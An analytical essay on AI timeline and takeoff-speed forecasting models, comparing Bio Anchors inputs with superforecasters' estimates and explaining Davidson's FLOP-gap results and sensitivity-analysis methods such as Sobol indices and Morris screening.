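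Hadshar attributes most of the difference from Cotra to the slower growth rates for prices and spending, and names the doubling time of spending as the biggest single factor. However, none of the median dates shows the effect of changing that input alone. Hadshar did test one input separately, raising the superforecasters' halving time for the requirement from 1.6 years to 2.72, and the results barely changed.

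Hadshar acknowledges several limits to the exercise. The tournament had no question about the 2020 requirement, although the model is very sensitive to it. If that requirement were low enough, the superforecasters' other inputs would be consistent with very short timelines. The tournament's questions also match Cotra's inputs only roughly. The hardware question was about retail prices, while large companies pay two to three times less, and the algorithms question covered only image classification and only the years to 2030.

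The superforecasters' own views don't match the 2090 date. When the institute asked them directly, their median probability of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, compared with about 35% from Cotra's model using their inputs. The survey defined the milestone as a year in which world output exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. Hadshar thinks the superforecasters would probably reject the model's assumptions.

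### Growth in spending and the cap on it

The two spending inputs interact, because the growth rate of spending stops mattering once spending reaches the cap. If the largest economy produces $24 trillion in 2025 and grows 3% a year, the cap is $240 billion in 2025 and about $500 billion in 2050. For simplicity, spending in this example grows at a constant rate until it reaches the cap, although in Cotra's forecast the growth slows gradually.

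| Spending in 2025 | In 2050, doubling every 8.4 years | In 2050, doubling every 2.5 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 million | $0.28 billion | $36 billion | 130 |
| $1 billion | $7.9 billion | $500 billion (at the cap) | 64 |
| $100 billion | $500 billion (at the cap) | $500 billion (at the cap) | 1 |

Without the cap, the ratio would be 130 in every row. With it, testing the growth rate from a starting value of $100 billion would show no effect on spending in 2050, while testing it from $35 million would show a difference of more than two OOMs.

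The cap also limits the effect of a discrepancy in the sources. Epoch AI gives Cotra's doubling time after 2025 as two years instead of 2.5. Starting from $1 billion, spending reaches the cap in about 2042 at the faster rate and 2047 at the slower one. The two paths are identical after 2047, so the discrepancy doesn't change the arrival date for any requirement that first becomes affordable after that. With both of the superforecasters' spending inputs, spending is only about $17 billion in 2100, far below the cap.

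### Why single replacements do not add up

Replacing one input at a time and adding the results does not explain the 40-year shift, as a simplified version of Bio Anchors shows. This version uses the spending cap above and a single requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, from the middle of Cotra's distribution. With Cotra's inputs, the requirement halves every three years. In both sets of inputs, algorithmic gains stop after three orders of magnitude, the model's ceiling for that anchor. Transformative AI becomes affordable in 2045 with Cotra's inputs and in 2081 with the superforecasters'.

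| Input replaced | Change from 2045, putting in the superforecasters' value (years) | Change from 2081, putting in Cotra's value (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of spending | +7 | −24 |
| Halving time of prices | +4 | −17 |
| Starting cost of the largest run | +4 | −13 |
| Starting FLOP per dollar | +2 | −7 |
| Halving time of the requirement | −4 | 0 |
| Sum of the five | +13 | −61 |
| All five together | +36 | −36 |

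Both columns show effects at the defaults, but each uses a different set of defaults. The doubling time of spending has the largest effect in both, as Hadshar's ranking would suggest, but it moves the arrival date by seven years in one and 24 in the other.

Lower starting values delay arrival much more when growth is also slower, mainly because they add OOMs to cover before reaching the requirement, and slower growth makes each OOM take longer. An extra OOM takes about three years at Cotra's growth rates, but about nine at the superforecasters' rates once algorithms have reached their ceiling.

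The ceiling also explains the zero in the last column. By 2081, algorithms have delivered all the gains the model allows, whether the requirement halves every 1.6 years or every three. The ceiling is probably also why changing this input had so little effect in Hadshar's separate test.

Changing inputs one at a time can also produce shifts that add up to more than the shift from changing them together. *Takeoff speeds update*, a 2025 revision of Davidson's model, which builds on Bio Anchors, reports two changes both separately and together. Faster growth in compute and algorithms moves full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the training requirement by almost four orders of magnitude moves it to 2032. These shifts total about 13 years, but making both changes moves the date only about 11 years, to late 2028. A lower requirement takes less growth to reach, so faster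 growth saves less time.

Replacing inputs one at a time can also produce forecasts nobody made. Combining Cotra's $1 billion with the superforecasters' 8.4-year doubling time gives $7.9 billion in 2050, which is far less than Cotra expected and far more than the median superforecaster did. The 8.4 years came from the superforecasters' figures for 2024 and 2050, and someone who had started from $1 billion might well have chosen a different growth rate. Replacing the whole set keeps such linked values together but doesn't show which of them changed the result.

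### The inputs against later evidence

According to estimates that Hadshar cites, the largest training run by 2023 had cost more than the $35 million that superforecasters forecast for 2024, but less than a tenth of the $1 billion that Cotra forecast for 2025. *Takeoff speeds update* puts growth in spending at about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest run cost $35 million to $100 million in 2023 and that growth continued, the largest would cost $220 million to $625 million in 2025 and $550 million to $1.6 billion in 2026. These extrapolated costs are much closer to Cotra's figure than to the superforecasters'.

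Spending that grows 2.5-fold a year doubles every nine months. This does not yet refute Cotra's doubling time of 2.5 years, because she expected spending to grow rapidly until 2025 and more slowly after that. It is much harder to reconcile with a doubling time of 8.4 years.

The superforecasters' estimate that algorithmic progress halves the compute requirement every 19 months was too slow, but it was closer than Cotra's 24 to 42 months. *Takeoff speeds update* and Astral Codex Ten both use an Epoch AI estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, which halves the requirement in under eight months. The fivefold annual growth in METR's note would halve it in about five.

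Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other major part of the model. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months. She used a longer halving time because she expected slower progress towards transformative AI than on a narrow, well-defined task. Astral Codex Ten argues that this adjustment went in the wrong direction, since later research found faster progress on hard tasks, where more improvements remain to be made.

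In Astral Codex Ten's comparison, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, against the 3.6-fold that Cotra and Davidson expected, and most of the gap came from algorithms. According to the retrospective, correcting this one input would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations. That may be too generous to the original model, which caps algorithmic gains at three orders of magnitude. In the simplified version above, tripling efficiency each year reaches the cap in just over six years and moves Cotra's date only from 2045 to 2041. Without the cap, the date would be 2035, so a test that varied only the growth rate would have missed most of its potential effect.

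Astral Codex Ten also claims that the choice of anchors hardly mattered, since keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain with a horizon of hours to days, leaves the estimates almost unchanged. Hadshar's statement that the model is very sensitive to the requirement can also be true, because that anchor is near the middle of the distribution, and dropping the extremes on either side doesn't move the middle. Moving the middle does change the estimates. In the simplified version, raising the requirement from 10³² to 10³⁷ FLOP delays arrival by 17 years with Cotra's other inputs and by 46 years with the superforecasters'.

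## The Full Takeoff Model: moving one parameter from its default

In Bio Anchors, AI never helps with the research that produces better AI. Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague at Open Philanthropy, modeled this effect in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), which takes the training requirement from Bio Anchors, with small adjustments, and adds automation, research budgets and economic growth. He also varied the parameters one at a time and ranked them by their effect on takeoff. The FLOP gap ranks second, and changing it moves the arrival date and the takeoff duration in opposite directions.

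### From training compute to automated tasks

Davidson's default training requirement for AGI is 10³⁶ FLOP using 2020 algorithms. The default FLOP gap is four orders of magnitude, so training AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks requires 10³² FLOP.

Davidson acknowledges that the evidence for the size of the gap is weak. Training the language model GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computation as training its predecessor, GPT-2. He guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five OOMs. Brain sizes suggest a smaller gap. If a brain 10% larger brings about 5 extra IQ points, one ten times larger would bring about 120, which seems enough to cross the gap. Davidson calls this extrapolation heroic. Training a model ten times larger might take 100 times the computation, or two OOMs. He settles on four OOMs and considers anything from about one to eight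 plausible.

The model's code turns the requirement and the gap into a full curve. It divides the gap into seven equal steps, measured in OOMs. The threshold for 50% automation is four steps below AGI, and the one for 20% is seven steps below. The curve continues down to the easiest tasks, ten and a half steps below AGI. Each entry here is a power of ten, so 32 means 10³² FLOP:

| Share of tasks AI can do | Gap of 2 OOMs | Gap of 4 OOMs | Gap of 6 OOMs |
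|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 50% | 34.9 | 33.7 | 32.6 |
| 20% | 34 | 32 | 30 |
| 10% | 33.6 | 31.1 | 28.7 |
| 5% | 33.3 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| The easiest tasks | 33 | 30 | 27 |

A wider gap lowers every threshold except the top one.

The effective compute of the largest training run so far determines which tasks AI can do. Automating a task also takes enough chips to replace everyone who does it, but Davidson finds that this is rarely the constraint.

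### How AI speeds up its own development

As in METR's note, automating a share *x* of research tasks multiplies the human work on each remaining task by 1/(1 − *x*). Davidson adds a second gain, because AI can do far more of the automated work than people did. The size of that gain depends on ρ (rho), a parameter for how well extra work on automated tasks can make up for scarce work on the others. At his default of −0.5, the combined speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *x*)³. Automating half the tasks therefore multiplies research output by between 2 and 8, and automating three quarters by between 4 and 64.

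Some inputs limit this gain even after full automation. Neither people nor AI can do the work of machines and equipment, so Davidson gives physical capital a fixed share of tasks. He guesses that unlimited AGIs with no additional capital would speed up hardware research about 100-fold but raise GDP only about sixfold. In software research, the limiting input is computing power for experiments instead of capital.

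Research then improves the technology, with diminishing returns. Davidson fits these returns to past data. Each time cumulative spending on hardware research doubles, FLOP per dollar doubles about five times. Each time cumulative spending on software research doubles, software efficiency doubles about 1.25 times.

Investment also grows faster once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, because Davidson assumes that companies and governments then "wake up" to its value. Resources for hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of about 4%, and labour for software research grows by 25% instead of 20%. World spending on AI chips doubles about every three years. The share of those chips used in the largest training run also grows quickly until it reaches a cap. Davidson gives this growth rate both as threefold a year and as a continuous rate of 72%, which is only about twofold a year.

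He built up his estimate of the takeoff duration in stages:

| Calculation | Takeoff duration (years) |
|---|---|
| FLOP gap divided by average speed, human investment only | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 12 |
| Full model with AI automation, default values | 5 |
| Median of the Monte Carlo simulation | 3 |

The first three rows show the effect of changing the model's equations rather than its parameter values. Extra bottlenecks add four years, and letting AI contribute to research and economic growth removes seven.

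### What counts as takeoff

Davidson's main measure of takeoff speed is the time between AI that could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that adopting the AI would be profitable and that organisations could make the necessary changes within a year if they prioritised it. The measure is based on what AI could do, so slow adoption doesn't lengthen it.

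Davidson calls the 20% starting point fairly arbitrary. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, could bring the figure to 5%, while at 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. He also reports the same interval for research tasks alone, and how long annual growth in world output takes to rise from 5% to 20%. One reason he prefers to measure capabilities, given in the *Takeoff speeds report*, is that economic signs may appear only long after AI has developed dangerous capabilities.

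### The published ranking

Epoch AI programmed the model and put it on a website where anyone can change the inputs. The site also has a "parameter importance analysis", which Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* calls a superficial sensitivity analysis. The analysis measures effects at the defaults, comparing a "conservative" value of each parameter, chosen to give a slower takeoff, with an "aggressive" one, chosen to give a faster takeoff. Davidson ranks the parameters that matter most for takeoff as follows:

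1. The training requirement for AGI.
2. The FLOP gap.
3. The penalty for doing research in parallel, which is the exponent λ in the law of research progress.
4. The returns to software research.
5. How much easier it is to automate AI research than the rest of the economy.
6. How tightly unautomated tasks limit research progress.
7. How far AI can make up for a smaller training run by thinking for longer.

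His summary gives the order of the parameters but not how many years each one moves the result, so the first might matter slightly more than the second or several times as much.

The order applies only to takeoff. Longer thinking time is last on the list, yet Davidson finds that including it moves the default arrival date about five years earlier. That probably explains why his summary gives 2044 for the default run, while the 2025 revision of his model starts from 2040. Algorithmic progress also has a large effect on arrival. Davidson assumes that efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, although most of the measurements he cites show doubling every one to two years. He estimates that assuming faster progress would move the AGI date two to five years earlier.

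### How the range decides the rank

A ranking of this kind depends on how far each parameter moves as well as on how much the model responds to it. Davidson's simplest calculation shows how much this matters. It divides a gap of four OOMs by an average speed of 0.5 OOMs a year, which gives eight years. The speed starts at about 0.7 and falls to about 0.4, so suppose that those are its high and low values:

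| Parameter moved | Range | Takeoff duration (years) | Difference (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.7 to 0.4 OOMs a year | 5.7 to 10 | 4.3 |
| FLOP gap | 1 to 8 OOMs | 2 to 16 | 14 |
| FLOP gap | 2 to 5 OOMs | 4 to 10 | 6 |
| FLOP gap | 3 to 5 OOMs | 6 to 10 | 4 |

Davidson considers a gap of one to eight OOMs possible, but he also says that a gap below about two, or much above five, conflicts with some of his evidence. His text therefore supports both of the wider ranges for the gap. Using the narrower of these two ranges cuts the gap's apparent importance by more than half. With a range of three to five OOMs, the gap appears less important than speed.

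The training requirement probably ranks first partly because its range is so wide. When Davidson lowered the median requirement by five OOMs, from 10³⁶ to about 10³¹, median takeoff fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. That is about a quarter of a year per OOM, and part of the drop came from smaller gaps. At the default values, crossing a gap of four OOMs takes five years, or more than a year per OOM. These figures come from different kinds of run, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that an extra OOM of gap lengthens takeoff much more than an extra OOM of requirement. But the requirement is much more uncertain. The anchors in Bio Anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range almost twice as wide as the widest one for the gap.

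Changing one parameter alone can also give the model settings that contradict what people already know. With a requirement of 10²⁹ FLOP and a gap still at four OOMs, AI could do 20% of tasks after a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Davidson says the largest run when he was writing used 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which on this curve would already have been enough for about 14% of tasks, but he thought the true figure was below 1%. If the requirement is that low, the gap has to be smaller too.

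Because the ranking moves one parameter at a time, it also leaves out interactions, although Davidson describes some in his text. He thinks that avoiding AGI before 2060 probably takes both a high training requirement and a narrow gap. If the requirement is high but the gap is wide, useful AI still arrives early and helps make the remaining progress. He traces most takeoffs of less than a year to a narrow gap combined with plenty of room to increase the share of the world's chips used in a single training run.

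### Why a smaller gap delays AGI

If the training requirement stays fixed, a narrower gap raises the threshold for every less capable system. As Davidson explains, AI that significantly accelerates progress therefore arrives later.

A simplified calculation with the model's own thresholds roughly shows how large this effect is. It assumes that effective compute starts at 10²⁷ FLOP and grows by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and that progress runs 1/(1 − *x*) times as fast when AI can do a share *x* of tasks. It keeps the requirement fixed at 10³⁶ FLOP and leaves out the jump in investment at 6% automation.

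| FLOP gap (OOMs) | Years to 20% automation | Years to AGI | Takeoff duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.8 | 15.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 9.6 | 13.0 | 3.4 |
| 6 | 5.4 | 10.5 | 5.1 |

Without any help from AI, reaching AGI would take 18 years. With a gap of two OOMs, AI starts to help only after 12 years, and the rapid progress at the end doesn't make up for the delay. With a gap of six OOMs, AI helps from the start. Each OOM added to the gap makes AGI arrive 1.25 years earlier and takeoff last about ten months longer.

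In the full model, the jump in investment should strengthen the gap's effect on arrival. Narrowing the gap from four orders of magnitude to two raises the threshold for 6% automation from about 10³⁰·⁷ FLOP to 10³³·³, which delays the jump considerably.

### What the critics dispute

Davidson's referee only called this result counter-intuitive, but other critics object to the shape of the curve. Suppose someone decides that the hardest tasks need three more OOMs of compute than Davidson assumed, but still thinks 20% automation needs 10³². They would set the requirement to 10³⁹ and the gap to seven OOMs. All seven steps then get longer, including those below the 20% mark, so the threshold for 5% automation falls from 10³⁰·⁶ to 10²⁹·⁵. Although this person has learned nothing new about easy tasks, the wake-up in investment comes about 2.5 years sooner.

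One defence of the curve is that if tasks are bunched closely above 20%, they may well be bunched closely below it too. The direction of the gap's effect doesn't depend on this feature. If the simplified calculation keeps the thresholds below 20% at their default distances from the 20% mark, narrowing the gap from four OOMs to two still delays AGI by 2.3 years, compared with 2.5 before.

The critics' more serious objection is that, in the real world, whatever widens the gap may change other parameters as well. If the last tasks are unusually hard to automate, for example, they may also hold up research more. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post about the report, Davidson says that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means an earlier AGI, and he thinks this holds even for readers who reject his framework. But widening the gap from four OOMs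 to seven, lowering ρ from −0.5 to −1.25 and removing the option of longer thinking time together give a slower takeoff *and* a later AGI. The lower ρ alone reduces the largest possible speed-up at 50% automation from 8-fold to about 3.5-fold.

The critics are right that the takeaway needs an argument about which real-world causes change the gap alone, and their example shows that even an ordinary cause can change other parameters too. But the example doesn't refute Davidson's account of what the gap does in his equations. The other two changes in the example delay AGI, while the wider gap still makes it arrive earlier than it otherwise would.

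### The Monte Carlo results

Davidson also ran the model 10,000 times with all the parameters varying together. For most parameters, half the draws fall between the conservative value and the default, and the other half between the default and the aggressive value. No draw falls outside this range, so the conservative and aggressive values limit the forecast as well as the ranking of parameters.

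The results are forecasts from 2023, based on what Davidson then knew about spending and algorithms:

| Output | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year AI could automate 100% of cognitive tasks | 2029.6 | 2043.3 | 2100 or later |
| Years from 20% to 100%, whole economy | 0.8 | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Years from 20% to 100%, AI research tasks | 1.6 | 4.3 | 14.6 |
| Years from 5% to 20% growth in world output | 0.7 | 2.4 | 12.2 |

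Takeoff looks longer for research tasks because AI may automate them earlier than other work, so the 20% mark comes sooner. The percentiles for the 20%-to-100% durations cover only runs that reach full automation by 2100.

The median date for 20% automation is 2038.3, five years before the median date for 100%, but the median run takes only 2.9 years to get from one to the other. A minority of runs with very long takeoffs can widen the gap between the median dates without changing the median takeoff time much.

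Davidson correlated some of the parameters he sampled. He gave the training requirement and the gap a medium positive correlation, because expensive forms of training might be necessary for the hardest tasks but not for the first 20%. He also made investment grow more slowly when the requirement is high, and linked the growth rates of different kinds of investment. He now thinks he set the correlations too high, which makes extreme results too common. When a set of parameters implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, he kept the training requirement and redrew the rest. This lowered the median gap from 4 OOMs to 3.3, which is one reason the median takeoff is shorter than the five years produced by the default parameters.

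These links can hide the effect of the gap on arrival. Davidson reports three runs in which the requirement and the gap rise together:

| Training requirement (FLOP) | FLOP gap (OOMs) | Year of full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 10³³ | 3 | 2038 |
| 10³⁶ | 4 | 2044 |
| 10³⁹ | 6 | 2050 |

The last date may be wrong. Davidson says it is 8 years earlier than the Bio Anchors date of 2062, but the two dates are 12 years apart. Even if the correct year is 2054, AGI comes later as the gap grows, because the requirement rises too. In the simplified calculation, raising the requirement by three OOMs adds six years and widening the gap by one OOM removes 1.25, for a net delay of 4.75 years. Davidson's model gives a net delay of six years for the same change. Sorting the 10,000 runs by gap might therefore show that wider gaps go with later arrival, even though widening the gap in any single run would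 bring AGI sooner.

The relationship between arrival date and takeoff speed also depends on which parameter varies. Across the simulations, an AGI that is easier to develop tends to come with a faster takeoff. Lowering the median requirement to 10³¹ shortened takeoff and moved median arrival from 2043 to 2034. But if only the gap varies, an earlier arrival comes with a slower takeoff. A forecaster who learns that AGI is coming soon should therefore expect a fast takeoff, unless the reason is that useful AI appeared unexpectedly early.

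Davidson adjusted the simulation's distribution to produce his own forecast. He added about ten percentage points to the probability of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump, which the model does not allow. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% overall to account for slow deployment and for work the model leaves out, such as gathering data. His 10th and 90th percentiles are 0.3 and 20 years. These adjustments changed the spread of his forecast much more than the median, which stays at about three years.

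### What updated inputs give

The 2025 revision, *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, puts growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in the original interactive model. It also lowers the training requirement from 10³⁶ to about 10³² effective FLOP, on the grounds that AI could already do useful work equivalent to automating 1% to 10% of AI research tasks. With these inputs, its mean date for full automation of the economy is 2030. The central scenario gives 2027 or 2028, the aggressive one 2026 and the conservative one 2035.

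Davidson took the requirement from estimates based on the brain and used the gap to work out when weaker systems would arrive. The revision instead starts from what AI can already do and uses the gap to work out the requirement. Suppose that today's systems can do 5% of tasks. On Davidson's curve, AGI is 5.4 OOMs away if the gap is four OOMs, but 2.7 OOMs away if the gap is two.

| FLOP gap (OOMs) | Years to AGI if the requirement is fixed at 10³⁶ FLOP | Years to AGI from a known 5% automation |
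|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15.5 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 13.0 | 5.9 |
| 6 | 10.5 | 8.8 |

Both columns vary only the gap, using the simplified calculation with growth of 0.5 OOMs a year from different starting points. The first keeps the final requirement for AGI fixed, so a smaller gap delays AGI. The second keeps present-day AI fixed, so a smaller gap brings AGI closer. As evidence about present-day AI improves, the second column becomes more useful for forecasting, and it doesn't show Davidson's trade-off between an early arrival and a fast takeoff.

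## A reviewer's alternatives and what they take to compute

Davidson ranked parameters by their effects at the defaults. He asked a reviewer of his draft how to change this analysis. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer answered that such effects can mislead and listed four alternatives. Two need many new runs of the model, but Davidson could have calculated the other two from the 10,000 runs of his Monte Carlo simulation.

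### The four requests

The reviewer objects that effects measured at the defaults mislead if a parameter's effect is not balanced around the default values of the other parameters. Suppose that widening the FLOP gap by one OOM lengthens takeoff by a year at the default growth of investment, by half a year if investment grows faster, and by a year and a half if it grows more slowly. If the fast and slow cases are equally likely, the effect at the default equals the average effect. If the slow case adds four years instead, the effect at the default is far below the average.

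Davidson's defaults are somewhat suspect because they give a slower takeoff than he considers typical. Takeoff lasts five years with the defaults but only about three in the median simulated run. In the summary published by Open Philanthropy, he attributes about one year of the difference to a low training requirement ruling out a wide FLOP gap, and another year to the possibility that AI research is easier to automate than the rest of the economy. A ranking of parameters made at the defaults may still hold at other values, but this needs to be checked.

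The reviewer asked for one or more of the following, for both takeoff and arrival:

1. The average effect of each parameter, over all the values that the other parameters could take.
2. The same for the product of each pair of parameters.
3. The correlation of each parameter with the output across all the Monte Carlo runs.
4. The same for the product of each pair.

The reviewer says the average effect is a causal measure, while the correlation is closer to mutual information, which is how much learning one quantity tells you about another.

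The reviewer's request for the average effect of a product is ambiguous, because different factors can give the same product but different arrival dates. In the two-parameter model, *F* × *u* = 12 puts arrival 7.75 years away if *F* = 3 and *u* = 4, but 7 years away if *F* = 6 and *u* = 2. The reviewer presumably wanted the interaction between the factors, averaged over the other parameters.

A measure of interaction can only detect interactions that the model's equations include. The reviewer thought Davidson's equations left out an important one, because they treat better algorithms as equally useful at every scale. As evidence, the reviewer cited a comparison of transformers, the networks behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older type. The advantage of transformers grew with compute, and extending that pattern from 10²⁴ to 10³⁶ FLOP makes them about 150 times more valuable than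 they would be if their advantage were a fixed factor.

### The geometric argument and its limits

Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, offer a geometric proof against one-at-a-time designs, which they call possibly definitive. It is the argument about the ball inside the cube. For *k* inputs, the ball fills this fraction of the cube:

π^(*k*/2) ÷ (2^*k* × (*k*/2)!)

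The formula applies to even values of *k*. With ten inputs, it gives 306 ÷ (1,024 × 120), or 0.25%. Saltelli compares exploring so little to being totally blind to what the model does. With 30 inputs, the ball fills about two parts in 100 trillion.

Volume is a poor measure of coverage, though, because a random sample doesn't fill the cube either. A cube with 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and 1,000 random runs come near hardly any of them. The main advantage of random sampling is that its runs fall further from the centre. If every input is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, a typical draw with *k* inputs lies about √(*k*/3) half-widths from the centre, which is 1.8 for ten inputs and 3.2 for 30. A one-at-a-time run never gets further than one half-width, so it shows how the model behaves unusually close to the modeller's best guesses. Random draws also give averages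 whose error depends on the number of runs and the spread of the results, and adding inputs does not by itself increase that error.

One-at-a-time designs have advantages that the geometry doesn't capture. With 30 parameters, the default case and two alternatives for each parameter take only 61 runs, and the results are easy to read. The design also suits a reader who accepts the defaults. Someone who agrees with Davidson about everything except the FLOP gap should change only the gap, since averaging over the other parameters would bring in growth rates and bottlenecks that this reader considers wrong. The design is much less useful to someone who disagrees with five of the defaults, or who wants a ranking that people with different defaults can share.

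### Calculating average effects

To calculate an average effect, the modeller picks a few values of the parameter, draws *N* settings of all the others, and runs the model once for each combination of value and setting. The mean output at each value gives a curve. With *N* = 1,000 and two values, such as Davidson's conservative and aggressive ones, this takes 2,000 runs per parameter, or 60,000 runs for 30 parameters. Using five values would show the shape of the curve and take 150,000 runs.

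Using the same settings at every value makes the estimate more precise, because differences between settings cancel. In the two-parameter model with 1,000 settings, the average effect of *F* on arrival has a standard error of 0.05 years with shared settings and 0.075 years with fresh ones. Matching the precision of shared settings with fresh ones would take 2.5 times as many runs. With shared settings, the modeller can also calculate the effect at each setting and see how much it varies around the average.

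Measuring interactions takes far more runs. Each pair of parameters needs four combinations of low and high values, so testing one pair at 1,000 settings takes 4,000 runs. Thirty parameters make 435 pairs, which take 1.74 million runs. Testing only the seven parameters in Davidson's ranking leaves 21 pairs and 84,000 runs. But that ranking is based on effects at the defaults, so it may have left out a parameter that matters only in combination with another.

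### Paired samples for variance shares

Variance shares need even more computation if estimated directly. To estimate one parameter's first-order share this way, the modeller would fix the parameter at each of 1,000 values and average 1,000 runs at each value, which takes a million runs per parameter.

*A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens* (2026), which applies the method to a disease model, describes a shortcut. The modeller draws two independent tables, A and B, each with *N* rows of settings and one column per parameter, then makes a table C for each parameter by copying B and replacing that parameter's column with the one from A. With *k* parameters, running the model once on every row of every table takes *N*(*k* + 2) runs, or 32,000 for 30 parameters and 1,000 rows.

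In the two-parameter model, suppose a row of A has *F* = 6 and *u* = 1, and the same row of B has *F* = 2 and *u* = 4. The C table for *F* then has *F* = 6 and *u* = 4 in that row. B and C differ only in *F*, so the change from 8.5 years to 5.5 must come from *F*. Half the square of that change is 4.5. *F* differs between A and B in half of all rows, and B has *u* = 4 in half of those. The change is zero in the other rows, so the average over all rows is 4.5/4 = 1.125. Dividing by the variance of 3.375 gives *F* a total share of one third.

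The first-order share of *F* comes from comparing A with C. These tables have the same *F* in each row but unrelated values of *u*, so any tendency for their outputs to be high or low together must come from *F*. The covariance of the outputs is 0.5625, a sixth of the variance, so the first-order share is one sixth.

With another 30,000 runs, the modeller can also estimate the share of every pair. *Global sensitivity analysis based on Gaussian-process metamodelling for complex biomechanical problems* (2022) does this by adding tables that copy A but take one column from B, which brings the total to *N*(2*k* + 2), or 62,000 runs. That is far fewer than the 1.74 million needed for average interactions, but the pair shares don't give an interaction's direction or its size in years.

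Paired samples can also approximate the average effects that the reviewer wanted. Each row of B and C shows what happens when one parameter changes and the others stay at randomly drawn values. The modeller can plot the change in arrival date against the change in the parameter and fit a straight line, whose slope gives an average effect per unit. This requires no extra model runs, although the line may fit badly.

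In a test on a model with a few inputs, *Global sensitivity analysis of computer models with functional inputs* (2008) reports errors in the estimated shares of about 0.06 with 500 rows, 0.04 with 1,000 and 0.02 with 5,000. The first-order shares of 30 independent parameters add up to at most one, so their average is at most 0.033. If errors in a timeline model are similar, 1,000 rows would identify the few most important parameters but would not reliably rank the others. With 5,000 rows, the analysis takes 160,000 runs, or about two days on a single processor at one second per run.

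A model with random events inside each run needs even more runs. The disease model has such events, so its modellers average several simulations for every row. Ten repetitions per row would turn 32,000 runs into 320,000.

### Morris screening

Morris screening needs fewer model runs to find the parameters that hardly matter. The modeller runs the model at a random setting, moves one parameter by a fixed step, and runs it again. From this new setting, the modeller moves a second parameter, then a third, running the model after each move, until every parameter has moved once. With 30 parameters, one such path takes 31 runs and gives one estimate of each parameter's effect. Twenty paths from different starting points take 620 runs.

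Every step is a one-at-a-time comparison, but the other parameters have different values on each path. The modeller calculates the mean and standard deviation of each parameter's effects. The mean usually ignores their signs so that positive and negative effects don't cancel. In the two-parameter model, *F* has effects of 0 and −3 years, with a mean size of 1.5 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years. *u* has effects of −1.5 and −4.5 years, with a mean size of 3 years and a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

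The standard deviation can reflect a curved effect as well as interactions, although Inman and Hettinger interpret it as the strength of interactions. For example, if the first doubling of research spending helps more than the second, the measured effect depends on where the step starts, even if spending doesn't interact with anything.

Inman and Hettinger ranked the inputs of their biofuels model by adding the squares of the two numbers and taking the square root. The same calculation gives 2.1 for *F* and 3.4 for *u*, so *F* scores 0.63 relative to the highest-scoring parameter. They treated any input with a relative score below 0.025 as unimportant, which reduced their 220 inputs to 35.

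Their screening used about 4.5 million runs. The scores became reasonably stable, which they defined as no score having a 95% confidence interval wider than 0.05, only after about 750,000. That is still twice the cutoff of 0.025, so placing borderline inputs on the right side of the cutoff takes many more runs. For comparison, paired samples with 1,000 rows would take 222,000 runs for 220 inputs. Morris screening saves a lot of computation if a modeller only wants to discard obviously unimportant parameters, but much less if every borderline case matters. Inman and Hettinger planned to follow their screening with a variance-based analysis of the remaining inputs.

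### Correlations from existing runs

*Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) separates methods that work on the runs a modeller already has from those that need extra, specially designed runs. The correlations the reviewer asked for need no extra runs, because they can be computed from the 10,000 sets of parameters and outputs that Davidson's simulation had already produced. With that many runs, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.01.

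Those runs can give first-order shares too. The modeller sorts them by one parameter, divides them into 20 groups of 500, and compares the variance of the group averages with the variance of all the results. Total shares are harder to get this way, because almost no pairs of runs differ in only one parameter.

For timeline models, a rank correlation is often better than an ordinary one. It replaces each value with its rank, from smallest to largest, and then correlates the ranks. Training requirements can differ by more than ten orders of magnitude, so an ordinary correlation calculated with raw FLOP depends almost entirely on the few runs with the largest requirements. Taking logarithms changes that correlation considerably but leaves the rank correlation unchanged. However, ranks discard the distances between values, so a rank correlation doesn't show how many years a parameter moves the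 arrival date.

Regression can estimate all the parameters' effects together by finding the weighted sum of the inputs that best predicts the output. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) applies it to a flood model with five uncertain inputs, where one output depends on the inputs almost linearly. For that output, the squared regression coefficients, after rescaling all the variables to the same spread, nearly match both the first-order and the total shares, so paired samples add little. A modeller can judge whether such a match is likely from the share of variance the regression explains. If it explains 95%, curves and interactions can account for only 5%, but if it explains 60%, the coefficients leave out a large part of what the model does.

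### Why the correlation of a product is not an interaction

The reviewer's last request, a correlation between the output and the product of two parameters, takes almost no extra computation but is easy to misread. Suppose an output is the sum of two independent inputs, each with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1. The inputs do not interact, but the correlation between their product and the output is 0.99, because the product and the sum both tend to be large when either input is large.

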